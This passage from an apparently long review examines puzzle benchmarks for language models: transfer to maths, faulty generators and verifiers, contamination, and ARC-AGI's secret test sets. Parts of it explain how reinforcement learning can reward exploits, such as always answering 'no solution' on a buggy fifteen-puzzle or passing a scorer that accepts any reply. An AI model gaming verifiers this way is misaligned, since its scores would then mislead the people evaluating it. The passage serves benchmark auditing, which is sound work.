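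The model trained on all seven families improved most, from an average of 44.5% to 48.2%. Training on nonograms alone raised the average by 2.3 points, the most of any single family, while training on zebra puzzles alone lowered it by 0.6. On the puzzles themselves, the joint model did better at Sudoku, zebra puzzles and network connection than models trained on each alone, but worse at cryptarithms, magic squares and knights and knaves.

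The average gives each maths collection equal weight, although their sizes differ enormously. The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of problems, using the usual sizes of these collections:

| Collection | Before | After all seven families | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao2024 | 33.0% | 47.3% | +13 of 91 |
| AMC23 | 47.5% | 55.0% | +3 of 40 |
| AIME24 | 13.3% | 20.0% | +2 of 30 |
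| MATH | 66.3% | 67.3% | +46 of 5,000 |
| GSM8K | 92.3% | 91.6% | −10 of 1,319 |
| OlympiadBench | 32.6% | 31.9% | −5 of 675 |
| Minerva-MATH | 26.5% | 24.3% | −6 of 272 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from the three smallest collections, where the model solved 18 more problems. If every problem counted equally, the gain would be about 0.6 points instead of 3.7. Wong and colleagues conclude that puzzle training "reshapes the internal reasoning" of the model, which is a strong claim to base on these results.

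Other studies have found stronger transfer to mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) trained a base model, and a version of it already trained to follow instructions, on knights and knaves puzzles. After puzzle training, the base model scored 68.4% on a 500-problem selection from MATH, close to the 69.0% that the instruction-trained version scored before any puzzles. This suggests that some of the base model's gain came from general practice in answering questions, which other training could also have provided. Puzzle training helped less with programming, and the researchers suspect that the fixed format of puzzle answers is a poor match for code.

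*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) looks for a mechanism. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a stronger model's puzzle solutions and compared its written reasoning on hard olympiad problems before and after. Before the training, the model almost never proposed a hypothesis or backtracked from a mistake. Afterwards it did both, although it had trained only on puzzles. These habits could well help with mathematics. But the model was imitating the stronger model's style, so the same habits might have appeared after training on that model's solutions to anything else.

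### Why the results differ

Models in these studies improve most on the families they practise, while transfer to other families is uneven and sometimes negative. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, for example, training on knights and knaves brought the instruction-trained model to 99% on that family, while training on logic-grid puzzles mainly raised the zebra score. In both *RLVE* and *LogicPuzzleRL*, average transfer was better when models trained on more families.

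*REASONING GYM* reports transfer gains of more than 20 points across categories, while *OMEGA* reports almost none on most of its combined problems. The choice of families probably explains part of the difference. The algorithms training in *REASONING GYM* includes converting numbers between bases and solving cryptarithms, which use the same arithmetic steps as many algebra problems. The *OMEGA* tests are designed to require something that the training problems don't contain. Testing the same models on ordinary problems from a neighbouring template might have shown much more transfer.

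If the original model scores close to zero on a test, the test can't show a loss and may be too hard to show a gain. This floor effect can also occur in the training families. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) trained small models on four puzzles and found substantial learning on only one, rearranging stacks of blocks. The best model for that puzzle still solved 75% to 84% of larger instances. On the Tower of Hanoi, river crossing and checker jumping, no model solved more than about 1% of the validation puzzles, which were no larger than those in training. If evaluators had trained on one of those three and tested on a held-out family, they would have found no transfer, because the model had learned almost nothing that could carry over. Evaluators should therefore check that the ID score is clearly above its starting level before interpreting a failure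 on a held-out family.

The studies also used different models, amounts of training and answer formats, so the families can't explain all the differences in their results. The skill replacements in *OMEGA* and the rotation in *MindTopo* are better evidence of the families' effect than any comparison between papers, because each changes only the training families and keeps the same model and method.

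## What can go wrong when evaluators generate their own puzzles?

Most of the tests described so far depend on a generator that makes sound puzzles and a verifier that marks answers correctly. A fault in either can raise or lower a score without any change in the model's reasoning. For example, a model may score low on a held-out family only because the verifier rejects correct answers.

### Why evaluators generate puzzles

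A generator lets an evaluator control difficulty and make new puzzles after a model's training has ended. The model can't have seen those exact puzzles unless the generator repeats earlier ones.

Programs also tend to mark puzzle answers more reliably than language models do. In *AutoLogi*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had three people vote on whether each of 90 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct. The verifier programs disagreed with the vote on 3 answers, while GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a judge, disagreed on 17. One puzzle required Fuyi Station to be west of Huyao Station, and the judge approved an answer that had them the wrong way round.

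In *VisualSphinx*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) made more than 660,000 picture puzzles for under $1,000, but the number of really different puzzles is much smaller. The puzzles come from about 110,000 sets of pictures, and each set seems to yield six puzzles, four of which differ only in where the right answer appears among the options. The sets come from 40,000 rules, each drawn in three styles.

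### How Enigmata and SynLogic work

*Enigmata* (2025), one of the best-known puzzle collections, has 36 families in seven categories, including Sudoku, knights and knaves, codebreaking and sliding tiles. Thirty families have generators, and the other six use fixed sets of puzzles. All 36 have verifiers, which the researchers checked by hand. For each family, they chose settings that affect difficulty, such as the grid size and the number of blank cells in Binario. They then defined easy, medium and hard levels by how well models did at different settings.

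With 50 puzzles per level, the test set would have had 36 × 3 × 50 = 5,400 puzzles. It has 4,758 because some families didn't have enough. The researchers say they kept the training and test puzzles strictly separate.

*SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) covers 35 puzzle families. The researchers generated the puzzles for 33 of them and took the other two, zebra puzzles and ARC, from existing collections. For each family, they identified the settings that control difficulty and wrote a program that builds puzzles according to the rules. Automated checks confirmed that each puzzle had a solution. They then tried the puzzles on existing models to decide how easy and how hard the puzzles should be. A template turned each puzzle into English, and a separate verifier for each family marked the answers.

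### An audit of Enigmata

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) used Enigmata for an experiment on training several models in parallel. They generated training puzzles with the official program and took test puzzles from the published test set. An appendix lists the faults they found and repaired.

They removed 13,664 duplicates from the training puzzles, and 161,213 puzzles remained after all the repairs. They also dropped all the crosswords. The crossword generator used a fixed pool of clues, and 84.8% of the clue-and-answer pairs in the evaluation puzzles appeared word for word in training. It also filled gaps with made-up letters, so only 2.8% of the training crosswords had a real word in every entry.

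In five families, the written rules didn't match the verifier. In Countdown, the solver combines some given numbers to reach a target. The prompt required every intermediate result to be a positive whole number, but 27.2% of the reference solutions broke that rule. A model that followed the rule was therefore solving a harder puzzle than one that ignored it. The Light Up prompt had the opposite problem because it left out the requirement to light every empty cell.

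The verifiers themselves had faults in 13 families. Some rejected correct answers and others accepted wrong ones:

| Family | Fault in the verifier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Magic square | Rejected negative numbers | Correct answers failed |
| Two Hamiltonian path families | Never accepted "no path" | Correct answers failed |
| Light Up, navigation | Accepted only one stored solution | Other valid solutions failed |
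| Minesweeper | Compared answers with an incomplete list of mines | More complete answers often failed |
| Countdown, 24 Game | Accepted operators other than +, −, × and ÷ | Answers that broke the rules passed |

In a magic square, every row, column and main diagonal has the same sum. Here is one with a sum of 3:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | 4 |

The verifier would have rejected this square because of its negative numbers. It rejected 48.8% of its own reference answers for that reason.

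Errors like this can distort the generalisation gap as well as the scores. Suppose a model solves 80% of magic squares at every size, but the in-distribution (ID) verifier rejects 48.8% of the correct answers. The ID score is then 0.8 × 0.512, or about 41%. If the out-of-distribution (OOD) verifier is accurate, the model scores 80% on the OOD test and appears to do far better on unfamiliar puzzles than on familiar ones.

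Xu and colleagues trained models on both the original and the corrected puzzles, but they didn't use the corrected verifiers to retest the models trained on the originals. Their comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better training from that of more accurate marking.

Faults in a popular puzzle collection also spread to the studies that use it. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) train models to use logic-solving software and test them out of distribution on 1,901 Enigmata puzzles, using the verifiers supplied with the collection. The puzzles include the 24 Game, where the solver makes 24 from four numbers. If a verifier allows powers, it will accept 5² − 1 × 1 for the numbers 5, 2, 1 and 1, although the rules forbid powers. A model that writes code may be especially likely to try such operators.

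Enigmata isn't the only collection with these problems. *Reasoning Core* (2026) reports an audit of the 105 generators in one version of *REASONING GYM*. One family asks for a true-or-false answer about Conway's Game of Life, but its scorer gives full marks to every non-empty reply. The scorer converts both the reply and the reference answer to truth values in Python, where any non-empty text becomes "true", including the word "False".

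### How "no solution" earned half the marks

Enigmata's fifteen-puzzle had a fault that rewarded a model for not attempting to solve it. In this puzzle, 15 numbered tiles slide around a 4×4 frame with one empty space. The solver has to put them in order, with the space at the bottom right.

Exactly half of all starting positions in the 15-puzzle are impossible to solve. An evaluator can identify them by reading the tiles row by row, counting the pairs in which a larger number comes before a smaller one, and adding the number of rows the space is above the bottom row. A sideways move changes neither number. A vertical move carries a tile past three others, which changes the count of pairs by an odd number, and it moves the space by one row. No move therefore changes whether the total is even or odd. The solved position has a total of 0, so no position with an odd total can reach it. Swapping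 tiles 14 and 15 in the solved position, for instance, gives a total of 1.

Enigmata's generator was meant to screen out impossible boards, but its test had two sign errors. Xu and colleagues found that 3,070 of 6,024 boards (51%) were impossible, about the same share as a generator with no test would produce.

A model that always answers "no solution" gets 51% of these boards right without looking at them. A model that can solve every possible board, but never answers "no solution", gets only 49%. More generally, if u is the share of impossible boards and q is the share of possible boards that a model can solve, a model that answers "no solution" whenever it gets stuck scores

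u + (1 − u) × q.

With u = 0.51 and q = 0.4, the score is 71%, although the model solves only 40% of the solvable boards.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes the problem worse. A weak model is rarely rewarded for trying to solve the board, but answering "no solution" is rewarded half the time, so training pushes the model towards that answer. Its ID score could rise from near zero to 51%. On an OOD test of larger boards that all have solutions, it would score zero. An evaluator who didn't know about the sign errors might take the 51-point gap as evidence that the model's skill failed to generalise, even though the model had no skill at the puzzle.

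The problem would be hard to see in the collection's average. If all 36 families count equally, an extra 51 points in one family raises the average by only 1.4 points.

To repair the family, Xu and colleagues started from the solved position and made legal moves backwards. Every board made this way can be solved by reversing those moves. They also used search programs to check how many moves each board needs.

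### Patterns that training and test puzzles share

Even a generator without errors leaves patterns in its puzzles. If the training and test puzzles come from the same generator, a model that exploits such a pattern does well on both, so the ID test can't reveal that the model relied on the pattern.

For instance, *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) makes unsolvable mazes by blocking a junction that every route passes through. A search then confirms that no route remains, so the labels are correct. But suppose the original mazes have no loops. A maze with n rooms then has n − 1 passages between them. If each room and passage takes up one square, the maze has 2n − 1 open squares, which is always odd. Blocking one makes the number even. A model could then tell solvable mazes from unsolvable ones by counting open squares, without looking for a route.

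This trick works on mazes of any size, so testing on larger ones wouldn't expose it either. Testing on mazes from a second generator that blocks mazes differently would expose it, as would testing on mazes that people drew for other purposes.

Quality checks can create patterns too. Many generators keep only puzzles with exactly one solution. Sudoku players sometimes use this fact to rule out a digit that would leave a rectangle of four cells in which two digits could trade places, giving a second solution. A model that learned the same shortcut would make mistakes on puzzles with several solutions, even if it followed every stated rule.

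### Difficulty set by existing models

Liu, Fan and colleagues set the upper limit on difficulty at the hardest settings where either DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini solved at least some puzzles within ten attempts. They set the lower limit at the easiest settings where ordinary chat models solved no more than half the puzzles.

This is a sensible way to choose training puzzles, since a model learns little from ones it always or never solves. In a test, however, it builds the strengths and weaknesses of particular models into the set. If R1 and o3-mini can solve large Sudokus but only small mazes, the test will have large Sudokus and small mazes. A model with the opposite strengths would fail the Sudokus and have no chance to show that it can solve large mazes. The lower limit also removes many puzzles that the chat models solve easily, so the test exaggerates how far they trail reasoning models.

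The limits are also imprecise. A model that solves a puzzle on 2% of attempts has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten attempts, so luck can affect which settings count as possible. R1 and o3-mini were both released in January 2025, so the upper limit is now far too low to challenge the best models.

The researchers also filtered the puzzle families when they made an easier version of SynLogic for a model with 7 billion parameters. They removed eight families because the model still solved none of their training puzzles after RLVR. The model scored 44.4% on new puzzles from the remaining 27 families. If the eight removed families had been counted as zeros, its average over all 35 would have been about 34%. Both figures are legitimate, but the higher one covers only the families that the model could learn.

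Evaluators can also define difficulty by properties of the puzzle itself. *ClassicLogic* (2026) sets it by the solving strategies a puzzle requires. Its generator removes a clue only if a solver limited to the permitted strategies can still finish the puzzle. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) measures how hard it is to see that a claim about a logic grid is false, using the smallest number of clues that contradict it. If one clue puts the dog in house 3, "the dog is in house 2" has a difficulty of 1. These measures don't change when better models appear, but they may not match what is hard for language models, so evaluators still need to check that scores fall as the measured difficulty rises.

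### Puzzles and generators written by language models

People usually write generators by hand, which limits the number of families. Some researchers now have language models write the puzzles, the verifiers or the generators. This makes new families much easier to create, but it adds a new source of errors.

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to turn multiple-choice exam questions into open-ended puzzles. The models also wrote a verifier for each puzzle and a program that runs through every possible arrangement. If no arrangement passes the verifier, the models try again. Using this check, the researchers found that 23% of the first 139 Chinese puzzles had no solution, as did 11% of the English ones. When they asked a model to make puzzles harder by adding a constraint, about 30% of the additions made the puzzle unsolvable.

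The check misses other errors. If the verifier leaves out a written clue, the search will still find a solution, but that solution may violate the missing clue. The 3 errors in 90 answers come from verifiers that had already passed the check. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. It could also be higher for a model trained against these verifiers, because RLVR rewards any wrong answer that a verifier accepts, which makes such answers more common.

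In *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) have language-model agents write whole puzzle families, each with a generator and a verifier. The collection grew from 400 human-written families to 953 after two rounds. Several independently written solver programs must first agree on each answer. Five other agents then see only the puzzle's text and try to solve it by writing code. A family passes if at least three of them get the agreed answer.

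In a sample of 100 attempts, 55 families passed. The researchers identified a cause for 44 of the failures: 22 had programming bugs, 19 were unsolvable or had related problems, and 3 were ambiguous. The researchers recorded blind review results for 70 families, and in 11 of these, none of the five agents reached the agreed answer. At least one agent disagreed in 23 of the 55 families that passed. Some of those puzzles may just be hard, but others may have unclear wording that three agents happened to read the same way.

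Difficult families are not easy to distinguish from broken ones during review, so the review probably removes some good, hard puzzles. Liu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected families tend to be harder. The accepted families cost an average of $1.18 each. Checking took 88% of the total budget, so generation is cheap mainly when evaluators skip the checks.

Models may also score higher on puzzles written by a related model. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 59.1% on the human-written families and 65.7% on families written by DeepSeek's chat model, a rise of 6.6 points. The researchers attribute this rise to the two models' shared origin. But Doubao, an unrelated model, also scored 2.6 points higher on the chat model's families. Some of the rise therefore probably came from easier puzzles, which leaves about 4 points for the shared origin.

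A program can run without errors and still produce a puzzle with a wrong answer or several right ones. Feng and colleagues, who had a language model write programs that draw pictures following a rule and pictures that break it, acknowledge this. A model trained on similar puzzles never solved 39% of the ones they tested. They present this as a sign of difficulty, but broken puzzles would produce the same result. A second model rated 89.8% of the puzzles at 4 or 5 out of 5 for logical coherence, but it already had the intended rule and answer, so its ratings didn't test whether a solver could work them out.

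### Checks to run before the test

An **independent solver** is the most useful check, and it should read the same text as the model being tested. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, a separate program extracts the clues from the finished English question rather than the generator's records, so it can catch a template that prints "left of" for a "right of" clue. *Witness* (2026), which uses generated puzzle games, compares two independent implementations of each rule on small boards and discards the rule if they continue to disagree. Two programs can still make the same mistake, especially if the same language model wrote both.

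Quick solvability tests can let impossible puzzles through. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) note this limitation of the fast estimate they use to filter planning problems in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning*. They also check that the starting position doesn't already meet the goal. Because a language model could avoid errors by writing a generator that returns the same valid puzzle every time, they measure how much puzzles of the same size differ.

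In a **uniqueness test**, the solver looks for a second solution after it finds the first. *Taming the Search Space* (2026) does this for Hitori and Binairo. If there is a second solution, the evaluator can add clues or use a verifier that accepts every valid answer. Xu and colleagues removed 499 Enigmata puzzles that involved inferring a rule from examples, because more than one answer fitted the examples. For instance, a rule that turns 0 into 0 and 2 into 4 could be doubling or squaring, which give different results for 3.

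The evaluator should also **run every reference answer through the verifier**, which should accept them all. This takes minutes and would have exposed the magic-square fault. The Game of Life scorer in *REASONING GYM* accepts every answer, so it would have passed this check. The evaluator should therefore also test wrong answers, such as the reference answers to other puzzles, which the verifier should reject. Testing valid alternatives from the independent solver would catch verifiers that accept only a stored solution, like the one for Light Up.

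**Constant answers**, where every puzzle gets the same response, show how much a model can score without reading the puzzle. For each family, the evaluator scores "no solution", the most common reference answer and meaningless text. "No solution" would have scored 51% on the fifteen-puzzle, and meaningless text would have scored 100% on the Game of Life family. These scores are best reported next to the model's for each family, because an overall average can hide them.

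Finally, someone has to **read the puzzles**. Only 2.8% of the training crosswords were free of made-up words, so reading two or three would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Finding rarer faults requires reading more puzzles. If a fault affects a share p of the puzzles, the chance of seeing it at least once in n randomly chosen puzzles is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, an evaluator has to read 29 puzzles if the fault affects 10% of them and 59 if it affects 5%. Reading 59 from each of 36 families would mean reading 2,124 puzzles, so it may be more practical to read a few from every family and then concentrate on the puzzles that every model fails and those that weak models solve surprisingly often.

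## What do public and secret puzzle collections add?

Puzzles from an outside source are unlikely to share the patterns of the evaluator's own generator. They also let an evaluator compare the model with others whose scores on the same puzzles are already public. However, the puzzles may be in the model's training data, nobody can make more of them on demand, and the evaluator has to accept their difficulty, errors and licence. Keeping a collection secret mainly helps keep it out of training data.

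### Three outside collections

*ENIGMAEVAL* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,184 puzzles from puzzle hunts, competitions in which teams solve puzzles that often come without instructions. The solver has to find hidden connections between pictures and pieces of text. A skilled team typically needs hours or days to solve one puzzle, but the answers are easy to check. In early 2025, the best models solved about 7% of the standard puzzles and failed on the hardest, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

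A generator is unlikely to produce puzzles like those in EnigmaEval. But EnigmaEval is a poor test of whether skill at knights and knaves carries over to something new, because a model may fail if it misread a picture, lacked a fact or failed to identify the task.

KOR-Bench (Ma et al., 2024), where KOR stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning", is much closer to the tests with changed rules. The prompt states the rule for each question, so facts from training should be of little use. The five categories are operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and counterfactual situations. A wrong answer is easier to interpret than in EnigmaEval because the solver has everything it needs. However, the rules are public, so later models may have been trained on them.

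Halder, Saji and colleagues (2026) built the third collection, *RiddleBench*, from mock examination papers for Indian government jobs. They used a language model to transcribe the papers and then checked each of the 1,737 puzzles by hand. About 60% of the puzzles involve putting things in order, 25% are seating arrangements, 8% are about family relationships and 7% are codes, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on ordering. OpenAI's o3 scored 63% overall, with 80% on ordering and 26% on seating.

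Halder and colleagues attribute the low seating scores to weak spatial reasoning, but their limit of 8,192 tokens on each model's reasoning may have mattered more. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, solved 45% of the seating puzzles, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from the same base, solved only 13%. R1 more likely ran out of tokens than lost the skill during its reasoning training. Another reasoning model ran out in 55% of cases when the researchers asked it to choose between a right and a wrong answer.

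This also limits the value of published scores for comparison. A model that gets 80% on RiddleBench with unlimited reasoning hasn't necessarily overtaken o3.

### Errors, marking and licences

Puzzle writers make mistakes, and turning their solutions into an answer key can add more. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both problems unusually well. Its 23,777 puzzles come from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set puzzles for each other. The person who posts a puzzle normally knows the answer and marks the correct reply.

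One of the researchers, who knows the site, estimates that about 99% of these accepted answers are correct, but that about 5% of puzzles have more than one valid answer. Of the 193 puzzles that all nine models in the study completed without a technical error, no model solved 17, which the researchers call a "hard core". At the estimated rates, about 2 of the 193 would have a wrong official answer and about 10 would have more than one valid answer. Some of the 17 may therefore have gone unsolved because the official answer is wrong or is not the only valid one.

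To make the answer key, Sharma and colleagues first took the first hidden passage of each accepted reply, since people on the site usually hide their solutions. For one cipher puzzle, this passage described an intermediate step instead of giving the solution, the word TRON. A human check of 50 puzzles found 5 such errors. The researchers then had a language model extract the answers. Of the answers it extracted for the same 50 puzzles, 46 were right, 2 needed correcting and 2 could not be confirmed.

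Marking is also harder than with generated puzzles, because people and models phrase the same answer in many ways. A program that compared the text recognised only 45% to 60% of the answers that eventually counted as correct. A language model judged the rest. Replacing this judge with either of two others changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points, whereas changing the answer key moved scores by up to 2.8 points. The three judges agreed on at least 95% of verdicts, but they could still make the same mistakes.

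The best model in the study, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 75% of a 255-puzzle sample. Ciphers and "enigmatic" puzzles, which give little indication of the task, were among the hardest for nearly all the models. An evaluator who wants puzzles of a particular difficulty has to search the collection for them and may find too few.

Copyright can also restrict what an evaluator does with outside puzzles. The licence for Puzzling Stack Exchange allows anyone to republish a puzzle if they credit the author and keep the same licence, so *Puzzling-Bench* stores the authors' names. Halder and colleagues released RiddleBench under CC0, which gives up their own rights but not any that the publishers of the original examination papers may hold.

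### Models trained on puzzles and tested elsewhere

Outside collections are most useful here for checking models trained with generated puzzles. Liu and colleagues, who built SynLogic, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 by RLVR and tested them on several of these collections. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a selection of 23 tasks that early language models found difficult, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) is its harder successor. For comparison, the table includes the "instruct" versions, which Qwen's developers had trained to follow instructions.

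| Test | 7B base | 7B instruct | 7B SynLogic | 32B base | 32B instruct | 32B SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | 11.6% | 38.6% | 48.1% | 10.9% | 54.7% | 62.2% |
| BBH | 45.2% | 62.7% | 66.5% | 58.4% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| BBEH | 3.8% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 25.5% |
| MATH-500 | 64.6% | 76.4% | 71.8% | 68.6% | 82.2% | 82.0% |

On KOR-Bench, the smaller model trained on SynLogic puzzles scored 36 points higher than its base model. But the instruct version scored 27 points higher than the base model without any SynLogic puzzles, so much of the gain could come from learning to answer questions properly. The lead over the instruct version, 9.5 points for the smaller model and 7.5 for the larger, is a more cautious estimate of what the puzzles added, though it may also reflect the many other differences between the two kinds of training. On BBEH, the smaller puzzle-trained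 model did worse than the instruct version.

Some of these tests are also less independent of the training than they appear. Liu and colleagues took some of their training families from BBH and BBEH, writing new generators for them, and they acknowledge an overlap with KOR-Bench. They found no puzzle that appears in both the training data and the tests, but the shared families aren't held out, so part of each score measures how well the model handles familiar tasks that are worded differently. Scoring the shared and unfamiliar families separately would show how much of the gain came from the unfamiliar ones.

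ZebraLogic and ARC-AGI can't serve as outside sources for these models at all, because SynLogic's zebra and grid puzzles came from them.

The main model in *Enigmata*, also a 32-billion-parameter Qwen, scored 32.8% on ARC-AGI and 0.6% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. *Enigmata* reports that the model beat o1 and o3-mini on both. On a set of 120 puzzles, 0.6% is less than one puzzle, so the ARC-AGI-2 result is almost no evidence that the model is better. The paper also reports gains on advanced maths and science tests when the puzzles were added to the training of a much larger model, Seed1.5-Thinking.

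Enigmata may overlap with public tests. In the portion that Sun and Meel used, 140 of the 1,901 puzzles belong to families named after ZebraLogic, BIG-bench and FOLIO, a public set of logic questions. The names suggest that these puzzles were copied from those collections or modeled on them. An evaluator should compare any of the three with the training puzzles before using it as an outside test for an Enigmata-trained model.

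### Has the model seen the test?

If a model's training data is public, an evaluator can search it for the test puzzles, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Otherwise, the evaluator has to judge from the model's behaviour whether it was trained on the puzzles.

One method is to show the model part of a question and ask it to continue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues tried this with MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH collection. After seeing the first 60% of each question, a Qwen2.5 maths model reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. It completed none of the questions in a collection published after its release. This comparison makes it very unlikely that guessing predictable endings explains the result.

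The SynLogic models started from Qwen2.5, so their gains on MATH-500 may partly reflect better recall of problems from pretraining. Contamination could also help explain why, in *REASONING GYM*, the same maths training helped a Qwen model on MATH far more than it helped a Llama model. Neither study tested this explanation.

Completing a question shows that the model has seen it, but not how much that raised its score. For example, exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles with their solutions seemed to add only about 5 points through recall. Failing to complete a question is even weaker evidence, because the model may have seen a paraphrase, or may remember the answer without being able to recite the question.

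Another method is to compare a model's scores on puzzles from before and after the end of its training data. All nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted after April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. Contamination may not explain these drops, because the largest was for Grok 4.7, whose developer says its training data runs to June 2026, a period that includes the newer puzzles. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the same stated cutoff and dropped 16 points.

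Harder puzzles would explain these two drops better than contamination would, although a puzzle posted a few weeks before the cutoff may barely appear in the training data. Six of the models also did better on puzzles from 2021 to April 2026 than on older ones, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that older puzzles have had more time to leak. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to have measured contamination. They had only 56 puzzles from after April 2026, and only the three largest drops were more than twice their standard error.

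An evaluator can also test for memorisation by removing information that the solver needs. Sharma and colleagues withheld the pictures from 100 picture puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 28% of them. The text alone was probably enough to solve some of them, since the model did no worse on puzzles posted after its training ended (32%) than on those from 2020 or earlier (26%). Without the newer puzzles, the result might have looked like proof of memorisation.

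### Four sources of test programs

Working out what a short program will output is itself a kind of logic puzzle, and it has given researchers a direct comparison of sources. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, gave ten models a program and an input and asked for the output. The programs came from four sources:

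- GPT-4o wrote 112 common functions for handling lists, such as sorting and searching.
- A generator assembled 100 list-handling programs at random from a small set of operations.
- Competitors on the site LeetCode wrote solutions to contest problems. Some dated from mid-2023, before the end of every model's training data, and some from August 2024 or later, after it.
- The researchers altered one detail in each of these programs, for instance by turning a plus into a minus.

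They kept an altered program only if it ran without error and gave a different output from the original. When several qualified, they chose the one that used lines most similar to the original's, so that the work stayed about the same. The table gives accuracy on the original programs, then on the altered ones.

| Programs | DeepSeek-Coder 33B (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) | o3-mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
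| By a language model | 92% → 37% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Random | 46% → 46% | 91% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| Human, before cutoff | 47% → 24% | 91% → 78% | 100% → 100% |
| Human, after cutoff | 35% → 26% | 89% → 80% | 100% → 100% |

DeepSeek-Coder scored very well on the functions that GPT-4o wrote, but its score fell by 54 points when one detail changed. On most of the altered functions, it gave the original function's output, which suggests that it recognised the function instead of following the code. Altering the random programs caused no such drop, so the alterations don't seem to make programs harder in general.

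Misleading names may account for part of the drop, however. GPT-4o gave its functions descriptive names, and an altered function can still be called "binary_search" when it no longer searches correctly. The random programs avoid this problem by using names like "f1".

The human-written programs show that a new puzzle isn't necessarily out of distribution. GPT-4o did almost as well on programs from after its training cutoff as on older ones, but altering the newer programs lowered its score by 10 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that people keep writing code in familiar patterns. Similarly, a knights-and-knaves puzzle that someone posts tomorrow will be new to every model, but most models will have trained on many like it.

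The researchers also showed each model both versions of a program, without saying that one was altered, and asked it to pick the one it was more confident about. For the functions written by GPT-4o, o3-mini picked the original 97% of the time, although it could handle either version. For the random programs, it picked the original about half the time. Some puzzles can therefore be more familiar to a model even when its answers don't depend on that familiarity. This method may also detect something other than exposure, since an ordinary search function makes more sense than a broken one.

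These programs are too easy to separate current models, since o3-mini scores about 99% or more on everything. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) found that models that did well on simple programs written by language models struggled with code from real projects.

### How ARC-AGI keeps its puzzles secret

The best-known secret puzzles belong to ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet devised. *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for developers, lists four sets of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2:

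| Set | Puzzles | Use | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | About 1,000 | Developing systems | Everyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | A final check by the developer | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | Leaderboard for open and commercial models | The organisers, and companies whose hosted models take the test |
| Private | 120 | Deciding the annual contest | The organisers and the contest platform |

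Outsiders can't check a secret set for errors, so the organisers need another way to show that the puzzles are sound. According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without special training, and most public collections lack such evidence.

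A model that does much better on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones may have trained on the public ones. The company Poetiq noticed this gap in many models, and The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* calls contamination the likely cause. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so the organisers would need to match their difficulty using people's results before testing any model.

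Other evidence also suggests that ARC puzzles are in training data. Some models used the right colours for ARC's number codes although the prompt hadn't mentioned the colours, according to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organisers' analysis. This shows that the models had learned the format, but not that any secret puzzle leaked.

### What a test gives away

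The semi-private set is only partly secret because testing a commercial model usually means sending the puzzles to its maker's servers. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the contest, did this in September 2026 with a newer set of interactive games, as it reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If a company keeps the prompts it receives, the puzzles could end up in a later model's training data, even by accident. The company wouldn't have the official answers, but its staff or a stronger model could solve the puzzles.

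A promise to delete the prompts reduces the risk, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company deleted them. If the company insists on keeping the prompts, the evaluator can either leave the model untested or treat the set as exposed from then on. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can avoid the problem by running the test on their own computers. Private ARC-AGI-2 tests work this way, since every entry has to run without internet access.

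Even when nobody sees the puzzles, a team can learn a little about them from each score. For example, it could submit a version of its program that skips every grid wider than 20 cells and see how many points it loses. A score on 120 puzzles has at most a few hundred possible values, so it carries less than 9 bits of information, whereas specifying a single 10×10 grid in ten colours takes 100 × log₂10, or about 332 bits.

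Choosing among many entries is a bigger problem. Suppose 100 entries each have an 85% chance of solving any given puzzle, independently of the others. They would solve 102 of the 120 puzzles on average, but the luckiest would typically solve about 111, or 92.5%. A team that picked its entry by best score would then overestimate that entry's accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. Real entries often fail on the same puzzles, so the effect is usually smaller.

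Teams submitted 17,789 entries to the contests in 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024) and 15,154 in 2025 (ARC Prize). The 2026 total was 98,208, but it covers two contests. With so many entries, some can score well on the public leaderboard by luck. The organisers reduce this problem by deciding the winners on the private set, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* explains, so a lucky entry has to do well again on different puzzles.

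### The ARC Prize results of December 2026

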